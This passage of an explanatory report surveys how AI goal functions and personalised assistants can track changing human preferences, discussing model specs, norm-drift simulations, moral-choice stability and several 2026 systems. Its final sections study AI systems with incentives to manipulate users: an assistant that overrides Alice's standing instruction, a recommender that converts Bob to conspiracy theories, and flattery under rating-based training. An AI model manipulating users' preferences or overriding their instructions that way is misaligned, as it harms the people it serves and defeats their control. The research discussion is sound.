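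Designers could also forbid the robot to affect anything outside the proxy, so that every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining this restriction with regular revision leads to the best possible state. At each review, the person includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot keeps the others constant. In the example, the system would first give up diversity for revenue until both scored 5, then give up well-being for engagement until both scored 5, for a total of 20. In practice, it is difficult to make a robot leave alone the many things that nobody has written down.

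### Written specifications for language models

The closest thing to a revisable goal function in everyday use is a document that a developer writes to guide a language model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives as examples OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced in 2024, and the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. These documents contain high-level objectives, prohibitions, rules and ways of resolving conflicts between them. They also describe character traits the model should have, such as curiosity and honesty.

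In both cases, the company that trains the model also publishes the values it should follow. The military framework of Elands and colleagues separates these two roles. The public had a larger role in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which researchers drew a model's principles from public deliberation. Tomašev and colleagues report that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. The experiment was about writing principles, so it doesn't show how the public would revise them after living with the results.

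In *constitutional AI*, a training method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. If the developer changes a principle, a model trained this way needs further training before its behaviour reflects the change. Models that learn from people's ratings of their answers have a similar delay, because the ratings reflect people's opinions when the developer collected them. The automated lorry does not have this delay, because it reads its current weights before every trip.

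The effects of revising the documents are also harder to predict than the effects of revising a numerical goal function. If a legislature raises the weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.5, an analyst can calculate which of the lorry's planned routes would change. Nobody can calculate the effect of changing "should usually" to "should" in a document, so the developer has to train the model on the new text and test it.

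Prose has an advantage when circumstances change, because it can explain the purpose of a principle and leave its application to judgement. According to Anthropic's constitution, clear rules are predictable but can lead to poor outcomes in unforeseen situations, while judgement can adapt. Tomašev and colleagues think that a document of this kind should in principle be more robust to change. A model with good judgement might therefore need fewer revisions than a planner with fixed weights. But the model's interpretation of a principle could also shift after retraining, even if the text stayed the same, and such a shift would be harder to notice than a new number in a published function.

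### Norms that keep moving

Tomašev and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what happens when social norms change and AI systems follow with a delay. They studied personal assistants that learn from their users, so their results apply only partly to a goal function that a legislature sets.

Their simulations contain 1,000 people, each with an assistant that keeps an estimate of that person's values. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions common to the whole society and 20 specific to the person's community. Another point, called the environment, represents the values that would serve people best under current conditions. It drifts slowly and sometimes jumps, as it might after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis.

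At every step, a person's values change a little at random and also move towards her neighbours' values, the environment and the assistant's estimate of her values. The movement towards the estimate, which has strength α, represents the influence of an assistant that behaves as if she still held her earlier values. The assistant also corrects its estimate at every step, moving it a fraction λ of the way to her current values.

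When the environment drifts at a constant speed, a single person settles at a fixed distance behind it. The delay in steps is:

delay = (α + λ) / (λw)

Here w is the rate at which she learns directly from the environment. With the default values of α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the equations give these delays:

| Assistant's learning rate λ | Person's delay | Assistant's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 steps | 320 steps |
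| 0.1 | 40 steps | 50 steps |
| 0.5 | 24 steps | 26 steps |

Without the assistant's influence, she would be 20 steps behind. An assistant that updates slowly can therefore make her values more outdated, while one that updates quickly has little effect. Tomašev and colleagues prove that a stronger pull always increases the total error in this setting, so any fixed strength above zero adds error.

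Sudden changes cause more trouble. After a shock, the simulated populations took longer to regain 90 per cent of their previous utility when the pull was stronger, and recovery was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In one simulation of an extreme shock, people with an α of 0.5 stayed near their old values. They continued to rely on their assistants because they still agreed with them, although neither had adapted to the new conditions. A town that judged its machines only by users' satisfaction could miss this kind of failure.

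The researchers propose weakening the assistant's pull and raising its learning rate whenever a person's values are far from the environment. Weakening the pull without raising the learning rate helps at first, but the assistant's estimate stays near the old values and later pulls the person back towards them. The researchers warn that rapid updates could make a real system swing back and forth. Unlike the simulation, a real system also couldn't observe the ideal values directly and would need a substitute signal.

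The model's most questionable assumption is that the environment always moves in the right direction. If a society began to abandon human rights protections, an assistant that held on to older values might do some good, but its resistance would count as an error in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is important for anyone using their results to argue for frequent revision.

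They also add a fixed constitution that pulls every assistant towards the same point. Suppose the best values for two communities with no contact lie at +1 and −1, and the constitution lies at 0. If α and λ have their default values and the constitution pulls on each assistant as strongly as its user does, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Revising the constitution more often wouldn't solve this problem if each new version still pulled both communities towards the same point.

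### Choosing the interval

A goal function that a legislature replaces every few years goes out of date in a simpler way than an assistant's estimate. Suppose it takes a year to survey the public, then write, test and install a new function. If the legislature revises the function every four years, the opinions behind it are between one and five years old while it is in use, and three years old on average. Annual revision would reduce the average to a year and a half but require four times as many surveys and tests. Even monthly revision would leave the average at just over a year, because each new function would still take a year to prepare.

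Frequent revision has other drawbacks. Engineers have to test every version, since a learned system may respond to a new weight weakly or in the wrong direction. Pedestrians have less time to get used to how the cars behave. Small differences between surveys might also change the machines' behaviour even though nobody had changed their mind. In the first self-driving car example, moving a tenth of the total weight from safety to time was enough to make the car take a different road.

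Interest groups may try to control the process whether revisions are frequent or rare. Few residents would answer a survey about buses every month, but a bus company could easily get its staff to do so. A revision every ten years would attract more public attention, but the company would also gain more from controlling it because the result would last longer.

The case for rare revision is strongest where people need to know the rules well in advance or where a temporary public mood could threaten a minority. The parts of the function that cover these cases could be revised less often than the rest. A town might reconsider the weight on travel time every year but change its minimum safety score only once a decade, after a longer debate.

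For the other weights, how fast machines change the world may matter more than how fast opinions change. If the recommendation system in the example worked twice as fast, it would reach its best state after two months and undo all its gains after three, even if the designer's preferences stayed the same. A regulator could review the function more often, or slow the change down by allowing only a few hundred vehicles to use a new function in its first year.

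People can also stop a machine on a different timetable from the one for rewriting its goals. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can switch the robot off at a review without having a better proxy ready. Similarly, a town could let a safety inspector suspend a function within hours and put human drivers back on the buses, but leave the new weights to the scheduled revision. The inspector could then prevent further harm without gaining the power to rewrite the town's values. The town would have to agree beforehand on what justifies a suspension, such as two serious injuries in a month, just as it does on the measure of success.

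## Telling changed preferences from noise, and following the change

When the town repeats its survey before a scheduled revision, the answers will differ from last time even if nobody has changed their mind. Some residents will be tired, and others will pick almost at random between two bus plans they like equally. *Preference drift*, a change in what people prefer over time, can shift the new weights in the same way. The town will change its function in response to noise if it follows every difference, but if it ignores small ones, it will miss a gradual change until it has become large.

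### How steady people's moral choices are

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's answers to moral questions vary over days. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons, and participants could complete up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 did so in all five.

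Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions saw each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions to stop people recognising the repeats. In the easiest cases, one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features. For example, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B 10, but B had waited seven years instead of one, had two children and no criminal record, and was ahead on the other four features too. In the hardest cases, each patient was ahead on four features.

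*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match her most common answer. If she chooses B eight times out of ten, her response stability is 80 per cent and her instability is 20 per cent. Average instability was between about 6 and 20 per cent, depending on the case, and was higher when the trade-offs were harder. These figures are further from perfect consistency than they may look, because even someone who answered by tossing a coin ten times would have an average instability of only about 38 per cent. The average would be below 50 per cent because whichever answer came up more often would count as the most common one.

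*Model stability* compares the decision rules that seem to lie behind a person's choices. The researchers fitted a separate choice model to each session's answers. They then had the models from two sessions predict the choice in 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated how far the predictions agreed beyond chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

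If two models agree on 85 per cent of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

A person's answers can be stable when her weights are not, and vice versa. If one patient is ahead on seven features, that patient wins under almost any weights, so her weights can change a lot without changing her answer. In a near tie, her answer can flip even though her weights have stayed the same.

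Keswani and colleagues split the participants roughly in half on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Decision model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but began by using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features in much the same way |
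| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

The group sizes are poor evidence of how common instability is, because a split at the median labels about half of the participants unstable however steady people are in general. People who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those with unstable answers but a stable model, which suggests that they deliberated less. Across all participants, however, slower answers went with slightly lower stability, as did harder cases and the use of more features, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of the instability.

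Unstable people were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everybody's choices together, but that model made more errors in every group. The researchers also trained the personal models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors clearly increased with time in three of the four comparisons.

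Most of these results could arise even if nobody's preferences had changed. A careless participant is hard to predict, and two models each fitted to 60 careless answers will differ. Better evidence of real change is that agreement between models fell and prediction errors rose over time.

Comparing answers within a session and across sessions would separate noise from change more directly. Suppose a woman has a fixed preference but picks the other patient by mistake one time in ten. Two of her answers to the same case will differ 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), whether she gives them twenty minutes or two weeks apart. If her answers two weeks apart differ 25 per cent of the time, mistakes at that rate can't account for the other seven points. Response stability pools repeats from within and across sessions, so it can't show this difference.

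The study was also short. Participants who completed all five sessions took just over eight days on average, and nobody took much longer than two weeks. Few people go through something in that time that might change their moral views, such as becoming a parent, losing their sight or surviving a road accident. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and those who came back for a third session may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out. The figures are a reasonable guide to how much noise to expect in a survey, but they can't show how fast moral views change over the years between two revisions of a goal function.

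### Which changes should count

Two residents might both give safety more weight than they did before. One does so after reading the town's accident records, so that resident has a reason for the change and will probably stand by it next month. The other does so because he stopped reading the questions halfway through, and he hasn't changed his mind. Most people would want the goal function to follow the first resident's new answer and ignore the second's.

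Choices alone often can't show whether a person's preferences have changed. In the kidney study, the participants with stable answers used fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have grown tired and looked only at what they cared about most, in which case an AI should arguably follow their earlier, fuller judgements. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case their later judgements are the better guide.

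The participants with unstable answers raise a similar problem. They may not have formed a settled view yet, in which case researchers should keep asking. Or they may think a decision about someone's life deserves fresh thought each time, which leads to some inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow such people's current preferences but point out their inconsistencies. They conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

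A town could do this fairly cheaply by showing residents two of their own conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by and why. It could also ask the same questions again on another morning, because a considered view should remain after tiredness has passed. The reasons people give are imperfect evidence too. In the kidney study, the participants with stable answers relied on few features but tended to report that more had mattered.

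Sometimes a preference seems to change because it depends on a condition that nobody recorded. If a woman prefers the fast bus on the way to work and the smooth one on the way home with her shopping, she has neither changed her mind nor made a mistake. The goal function lacks an input for the purpose of the trip, and adjusting its existing weights won't add one.

Individual slips matter less for a whole town than for one person's assistant, because independent slips largely cancel out over a thousand residents. Errors that many residents share don't cancel out. If tired participants skip the minor attributes, the survey will underestimate the weight residents give them, and surveying more equally tired people will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. A serious bus crash the week before the survey would also push most answers in the same direction, and people may have learned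 something from the crash or may only be alarmed by it. The town could repeat the survey after six months to see how much of the shift remains, but if the shift has faded, the town would still have to decide whether people had overreacted at first or had since forgotten something they learned.

### How far to move a weight

Even when people agree that a change should count, the new survey contains some noise, so it may be unwise to adopt its result in full. In a simple case, we can calculate how far to move the goal function toward the new result with a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements.

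Suppose the weight that residents really want to give safety moves by a random amount between surveys, with variance q. (Variance is the average squared size of a random movement or error.) Each survey measures this weight with a random error of variance r. Just before a survey, the town's existing estimate has its own error, with variance P. The filter closes a share K of the gap between the estimate and the survey:

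new weight = old weight + K × (survey result − old weight), where K = P / (P + r)

The survey reduces the variance of the estimate from P to Pr / (P + r), and drift then adds q before the next survey. After several rounds the two effects balance, so P = Pr / (P + r) + q. The positive solution is:

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

For example, suppose the current weight on safety is 40 per cent and a new survey puts it at 43. If q = 1 and r = 2, P is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 and K is 2 / 4, or one half, so the town should move the weight to 41.5. With a noisier survey, where r = 6, P is (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 and K is 3 / 9, or one third, so the town should move the weight only to 41. In both cases the other weights have to fall so that the total stays at 100 per cent.

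The town could estimate q and r by sometimes running two surveys a week apart. Those surveys would differ almost entirely because of noise, so the difference between them has a variance of about 2r. For surveys a year apart, the variance is q + 2r. If the two variances are 4 and 5, r is 2 and q is 1. One pair of surveys isn't enough to estimate a variance, so the town would need many pairs or would have to assume that several weights drift at the same rate.

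Cautious updates lag behind opinion that moves steadily in one direction. If the weight people want rises by one point a year, a town that always closes half the gap will end up one point behind after each revision, and one that closes a third of it will end up two points behind.

Sudden shifts cause a larger error. Suppose a fatal crash permanently raises the weight that residents want on safety from 40 to 52. If the surveys measure the new weight correctly, a town that closes half the gap each year will move to 46, then 49, then 50.5. With q = 1 and r = 2, the gap between estimate and survey should have a variance of P + r = 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. A 12-point gap is six times that, so the town could notice straight away that something unusual had happened. It should then stop applying the formula and find out why the weight changed. If residents stand by the new weight,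 the town can adopt the whole change at once.

The filter estimates what people want now. It follows a considered change in the same way as a lasting prejudice or a preference that the buses themselves have shifted, so it can't replace the judgement about which changes should count.

### Systems that follow one user at a time

An assistant that serves one person can learn from that person's reactions every day instead of waiting for a survey. Three systems from 2026 do this automatically, and they differ in where they store what they learn.

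*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PAHF that keeps written notes about each user. Before acting, the agent looks up the relevant notes and asks a question if they don't resolve an ambiguous instruction. If the user corrects it afterwards, a language model adds a new note or rewrites the most similar old one. In one example, an agent knows that Kate's favourite drink is Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She replies that she prefers tea when sleepy, so the agent adds that condition. When it later brings her tea, she has switched to coffee, so it has to replace the note.

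The researchers tested PAHF on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. In the household tasks, a robot had to fetch the right object or put something in the right place. In the shopping tasks, the agent had to choose one of three products or decline them all. In both settings, the agent learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, and the agent learned again and took a second test. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each version completed correctly.

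| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change in the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the agent with no memory at all. Its notes were out of date but seemed to settle every instruction, so it rarely asked. Corrections solved this problem, and also letting the agent ask questions made almost no difference in the second household test. The shopping results are harder to interpret. Every agent with a memory did much better after the change than before it, so the rise can't simply measure how well the agents adapted, although the agent without a memory showed no such rise.

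Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent needs corrections to follow a change it can't otherwise detect. Suppose the right choice between two actions switches once, at a random point in a series of 100 tasks, and nothing in the instructions reveals when. An agent that never learns from its mistakes will make at least 25 on average. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one per switch, if the task is otherwise clear and the user's correction truthfully identifies the right action. In the experiments, success rose over repeated rounds of tasks, but after that training PAHF still failed about 30% of tasks in three of the four tests and nearly 60% in the first shopping test.

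Updating after a single correction closes nearly the whole gap at once, which is ideal if the user has changed her mind. If she misspoke or was in an odd mood, the agent may replace a correct note with a wrong one and keep it until she complains again. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. Such feedback could be common from people as changeable as the participants in the kidney study.

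The method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, changes the language model itself. SDPO, as they call it, treats the user's next message as a comment on the model's last answer. It compares how probable each word of the answer was originally with how probable the same word becomes when the model has the user's reply as well:

signal for a word = log (probability with the reply / probability without it)

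For example, an assistant might begin a work email with "Hey" and the user might ask for a more formal version. If that request lowers the model's probability of "Hey" from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39, and training makes the word less likely in similar emails. If the user's next message is unrelated instead, the probabilities barely change, so training barely changes the model. SDPO therefore filters out this kind of noise, but it still learns from a complaint that the user would withdraw the next day.

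In the main test of personalisation, a small model summarised texts for a user who liked short, casual and simple answers. A second language model played the user and judged the results. The trained model beat the original in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95 per cent after 200. In another test, the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, for example from short and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon reversed its behaviour too, but the researchers show this recovery only as a curve and do not state how many interactions it took.

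PREFER, the system in Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, is the closest of the three to a goal function because it keeps explicit weights. It summarises product reviews, and its weights represent how much a user cares about each of ten themes that software has found in the reviews. The user rates each summary from 0 to 1. If the rating is higher than usual, PREFER raises the weights of the themes that dominated the summary, and if it is lower, it reduces them:

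new weight ∝ old weight × exp(step size × (rating − usual rating) × theme's share of the summary)

The sign ∝ means that the system then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose there are only three themes, scent, price and packaging, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A summary is 70 per cent about scent, 20 per cent about price and 10 per cent about packaging, and the user rates it 0.8 instead of her usual 0.5. With a step size of 1, the new weights are about 0.44, 0.38 and 0.18.

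When a simulated user's preferences stayed fixed, PREFER scored 0.40 over the last 20 rounds on a measure of how well the selected reviews matched those preferences, while a version that never updated its weights scored 0.10. The researchers then gradually moved a simulated user's interest from one theme to another. PREFER's weights followed with a lag, which the paper shows only as a curve. A version that always selected the best-scoring review sentences recovered less well than one that selected them with some randomness, probably because a system gets little feedback about themes it seldom shows and so is slow to discover a new interest in one of them.

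Roy and colleagues also make PREFER's steps smaller as interactions accumulate. This suits a fixed preference, because later ratings need only refine the estimate, but it makes a late change harder to follow. A Kalman filter has the same problem if q is zero. Its share K then shrinks with every survey, until new answers barely change the town's estimate.

### Simulated change and real change

All three groups simulated the changes in preference so they could compare each system with what the user wanted at every moment, which is impossible with real people. But simulated users don't change their minds as people do. PAHF reversed each user's beliefs in its household tasks, and SDPO's user reversed a whole style of writing.

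A complete reversal of preferences is easy to notice because most of the old choices are suddenly wrong. Smaller changes produce less evidence. Suppose a commuter's preferences shift so slightly that only one trip in twenty calls for a different route, so her assistant gets one useful correction every twenty trips. If she also complains by mistake on one trip in ten, mistaken corrections outnumber useful ones two to one, and an assistant that trusts every correction would do better to ignore them all. Roy and colleagues added random noise to their simulated ratings, but such noise averages out over time, unlike a tired user's habit of ignoring minor features.

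The tests with real people covered other questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations and found that most of them improved on standard tests of how well a model follows instructions. This suggests that people's replies contain usable information, but it doesn't show that a model can track someone whose wishes change. In the study by Roy and colleagues, 61 people compared a general summary of a film or show with one that PREFER had written for a particular viewing situation. They found PREFER's summary more useful in 69.9 per cent of comparisons, but this result didn't depend on anyone's preferences changing. Roy and colleagues also tested PREFER on preferences they had estimated from a real user's past reviews. Updating the weights raised the average rating by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because the starting estimate was already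 very accurate.

Keswani and colleagues had the opposite difficulty. They followed real people over time but couldn't know when or why anyone's preferences had changed. Researchers could get a better idea of when and why real people's preferences change by surveying them before and after an expected event, such as the birth of a first child or the opening of a tram line. They could also survey similar people who aren't affected by the event, to see how much answers vary without it.

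### Forgetting and conflicts between values

A system that learns continually also has to keep what it learned before. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for training language models in stages and describes the main danger as *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model learns new ones. This happens because the same parameters support many abilities, so an update for one can damage another. A written goal function largely avoids this problem. If a legislature changes the weight on comfort, the weight on safety changes only as much as needed to keep the total at 1.

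Engineers have three main ways to protect a model's old abilities while training it on new tasks, and each has drawbacks. They can mix old examples into the new training data, which takes storage and may conflict with privacy rules. They can penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Or they can freeze the existing model and add separate modules for new tasks, which protects old abilities well but makes it harder for the model to apply what it learned in one task to another.

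These remedies are easiest to justify for skills and facts, since a model that learns Italian should usually keep its French. A new value, however, may contradict the old one. If a town has voted to stop giving the young priority over the old, training on stored examples of its former choices would preserve the preference it voted to abandon. A penalty on changing important parameters could have the same effect, since those may be the parameters that need to change. Separate modules let the model keep both values, but someone has to decide which module applies. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that training on changing preferences has to reweigh competing ones instead of treating everything from the past as equally reusable.

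Kleine Buening and colleagues used SDPO to teach one model three preferences in turn, such as a dislike of empty praise, with 500 interactions for each. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones, though they had chosen compatible preferences, which made the test easier. Together with the reversal test, this shows that the model can add a compatible preference or replace one with its opposite. Many real changes fall between these two cases. A user who wanted detailed sources last year and wants short answers now may still want the sources for medical questions, and the model can't infer that from a request to be brief.

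Forgetting may also affect values that no individual user should be able to change. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use continual personalisation to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time, and SDPO alone can't distinguish such attempts from honest feedback. This gives designers a reason to keep red lines outside the part of the system that learns from users.

### What a learned estimate leaves out

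Under the framework of Elands and colleagues, a machine may not change its own goal function. A system that adjusts its weights after every user reaction seems to break this rule. Its designers could reply that the goal, to do what the user wants, stays the same and the system only improves its estimate of what that is. This reply is good for an agent that fetches drinks but weaker for a bus. The weight a bus gives to safety is itself the ethical decision, and it has the same effect on pedestrians even if the designers call it an estimate.

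How much people can still inspect depends on the system. Kate could read PAHF's note about coffee and ask for its removal. People can also inspect PREFER's weights, although software chose the themes they refer to. SDPO spreads a preference over the parameters of a neural network, where neither a user nor a court could find it. Explicit weights don't have to reduce performance. In a simulated comparison, PREFER's ratings in the final rounds averaged 0.70, while a language model with the recent feedback in its prompt averaged 0.47. The comparison favoured PREFER somewhat, because the simulated ratings came from the same kind of weights that PREFER learns.

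A learned estimate can also miss the standards that people set for themselves. A woman who often drives too fast may still vote for a lower speed limit, perhaps because she knows her habits. An estimate based on her driving would include the speeding, but a written function could use the limit she voted for. Participants in the Dutch traffic survey had a similar conflict over age. A written function lets people notice such a conflict and decide which side the machine should follow.

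Automatic tracking also changes whose preferences count. A bus passenger who rates every trip would shape the weights each day, while a pedestrian who has to jump out of the bus's way would never get a rating form. With a written function, the town can decide to ask both and can hold someone responsible for the result. If a thousand small automatic updates lower the weight on safety from 40 per cent to 30, the change happens without a vote that anyone could oppose or a legislator who approved it.

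A town could still use tracking as evidence. Software could estimate residents' current preferences between surveys and alert the council when an estimate differed from the official weight by more than noise would explain. The council would then find out why and decide whether to revise the function. For settings that affect only the passenger, such as the temperature or the music in an automated taxi, the system could follow each correction immediately, since a mistake would do little harm and the passenger could reverse it herself.

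## When the system changes the preferences it follows

A system that follows someone's preferences can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her request and supports her bad habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although the Alice who made the request might have been horrified by this outcome.

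The rule that a machine may never alter its own goal function doesn't prevent this, because the assistant's goal stays the same while Alice's preferences change.

### A model of preferences that a system can influence

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step choice that some planners use, has a single fixed reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The system's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, with probability

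T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Aliman and Kester left changes in preferences out of their function and relied on revising it when they occurred. The DR-MDP models these changes, including any that the machine causes.

In the main example, Bob has a low opinion of conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him keep his original views or return to them. His ratings depend on which Bob is asked:

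| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he later becomes a believer, while the conspiracy theorist he could become always wants to see it. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

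Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, where Bob rates each step by the views he holds at that step. Over two steps, doing nothing gives a total of 20. Showing him the theories gives −100 while he is still the original Bob and 100 once he is a believer, for a total of 0. Over three steps, doing nothing gives 30 and showing him the theories gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Converting him therefore gives the higher total over three or more steps.

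Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the system with one that does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is how the person's reward function would have developed without any intervention, and a policy influences her if it makes her reward function develop differently. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for that objective influences her. This definition includes accidental side effects, so a system can have an influence incentive without any plan to manipulate anyone.

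If Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should rate the first exposure much lower. Over a hundred steps, he would have to rate it below −8,900 to make inaction the better choice. But the conspiracy theorist he would become could raise his own ratings in response, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting them.

Adding up the ratings of different selves can even lead to a result that all of them oppose. In another example, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by five points. Yet over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while influencing her at every step except the last adds up to 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system influences her because her influenced self gives higher numbers to everything. Adding the ratings is valid only if her two selves use the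 same scale, which is as hard to establish as it was for Dora and Emil when they disagreed about the buses.

### Holding on to earlier preferences

One remedy is to judge every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects the original Bob, but it fails if the system first learns his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The best policy by that standard is to keep showing him the theories and, if he loses interest, to convert him back, whatever he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later without it.

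A system that follows a person's initial preferences can also end up changing that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate every further step of it at −10. If the assistant follows his initial ambition, it should still push him into poetry and keep him there indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues note that one can easily construct examples in which the person ends up arbitrarily unhappy.

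A system can influence people without persuading them. In a hypothetical video game, a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions, and the player gets a small bonus for doing the job she prefers, either delivering onions or serving soup. Doing a job makes her like it more. If she starts out liking only serving, a robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until she takes up delivering onions, because each soup gives her three deliveries to enjoy and only one serving. A robot that keeps following her initial preferences has an incentive to stop her from ever delivering an onion, even when delivering one would help the team, because she might come to enjoy it.

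### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what a system following each one would do to the original Bob and to Derek, if it plans at least three steps ahead where the objective allows.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
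| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores what she wanted before the influence |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural-shift | Those she would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives up on helping her develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May permit little except inaction |
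| Myopic | The person's now, with no look beyond the next step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | Those that someone has declared correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

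Under some simplifying assumptions, several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are close to the real-time objective, because users click on what they want at that moment. Standard training of language models on human ratings is close to the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering the reader or hiding information, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chatbots agree with users too readily.

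A system could also combine the values of a person's different selves. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should weigh the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. In Bob's case, equal weights for the two Bobs would give inaction a value of −45 per step and conspiracy theories a value of 0, so the system would still convert him. The original Bob would need about 65 per cent of the weight to prevent this. The system's choice also determines which future selves will exist, so it is unclear which ones to expect.

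ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The system must choose a UD policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other UD policy scores higher under one of these reward functions without scoring lower under another.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider this too cautious and argue that inaction always meets the criterion. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but it isn't Pareto efficient if another policy is better by one reward function and worse by none. Their complaint is still fair in practice, since inaction is the only policy that qualifies in Bob's case.

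ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of him would rather he drank two than one, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to frighten him. But his own rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he worries more and still misses his target.

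### Why a shorter planning horizon is no general cure

Bob was safe as long as the system planned only two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. Suppose a person can have one of two reward functions, a certain action moves her irreversibly from the first to the second, and nothing is random. If, in the long run, the system can earn more real-time reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then there is an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

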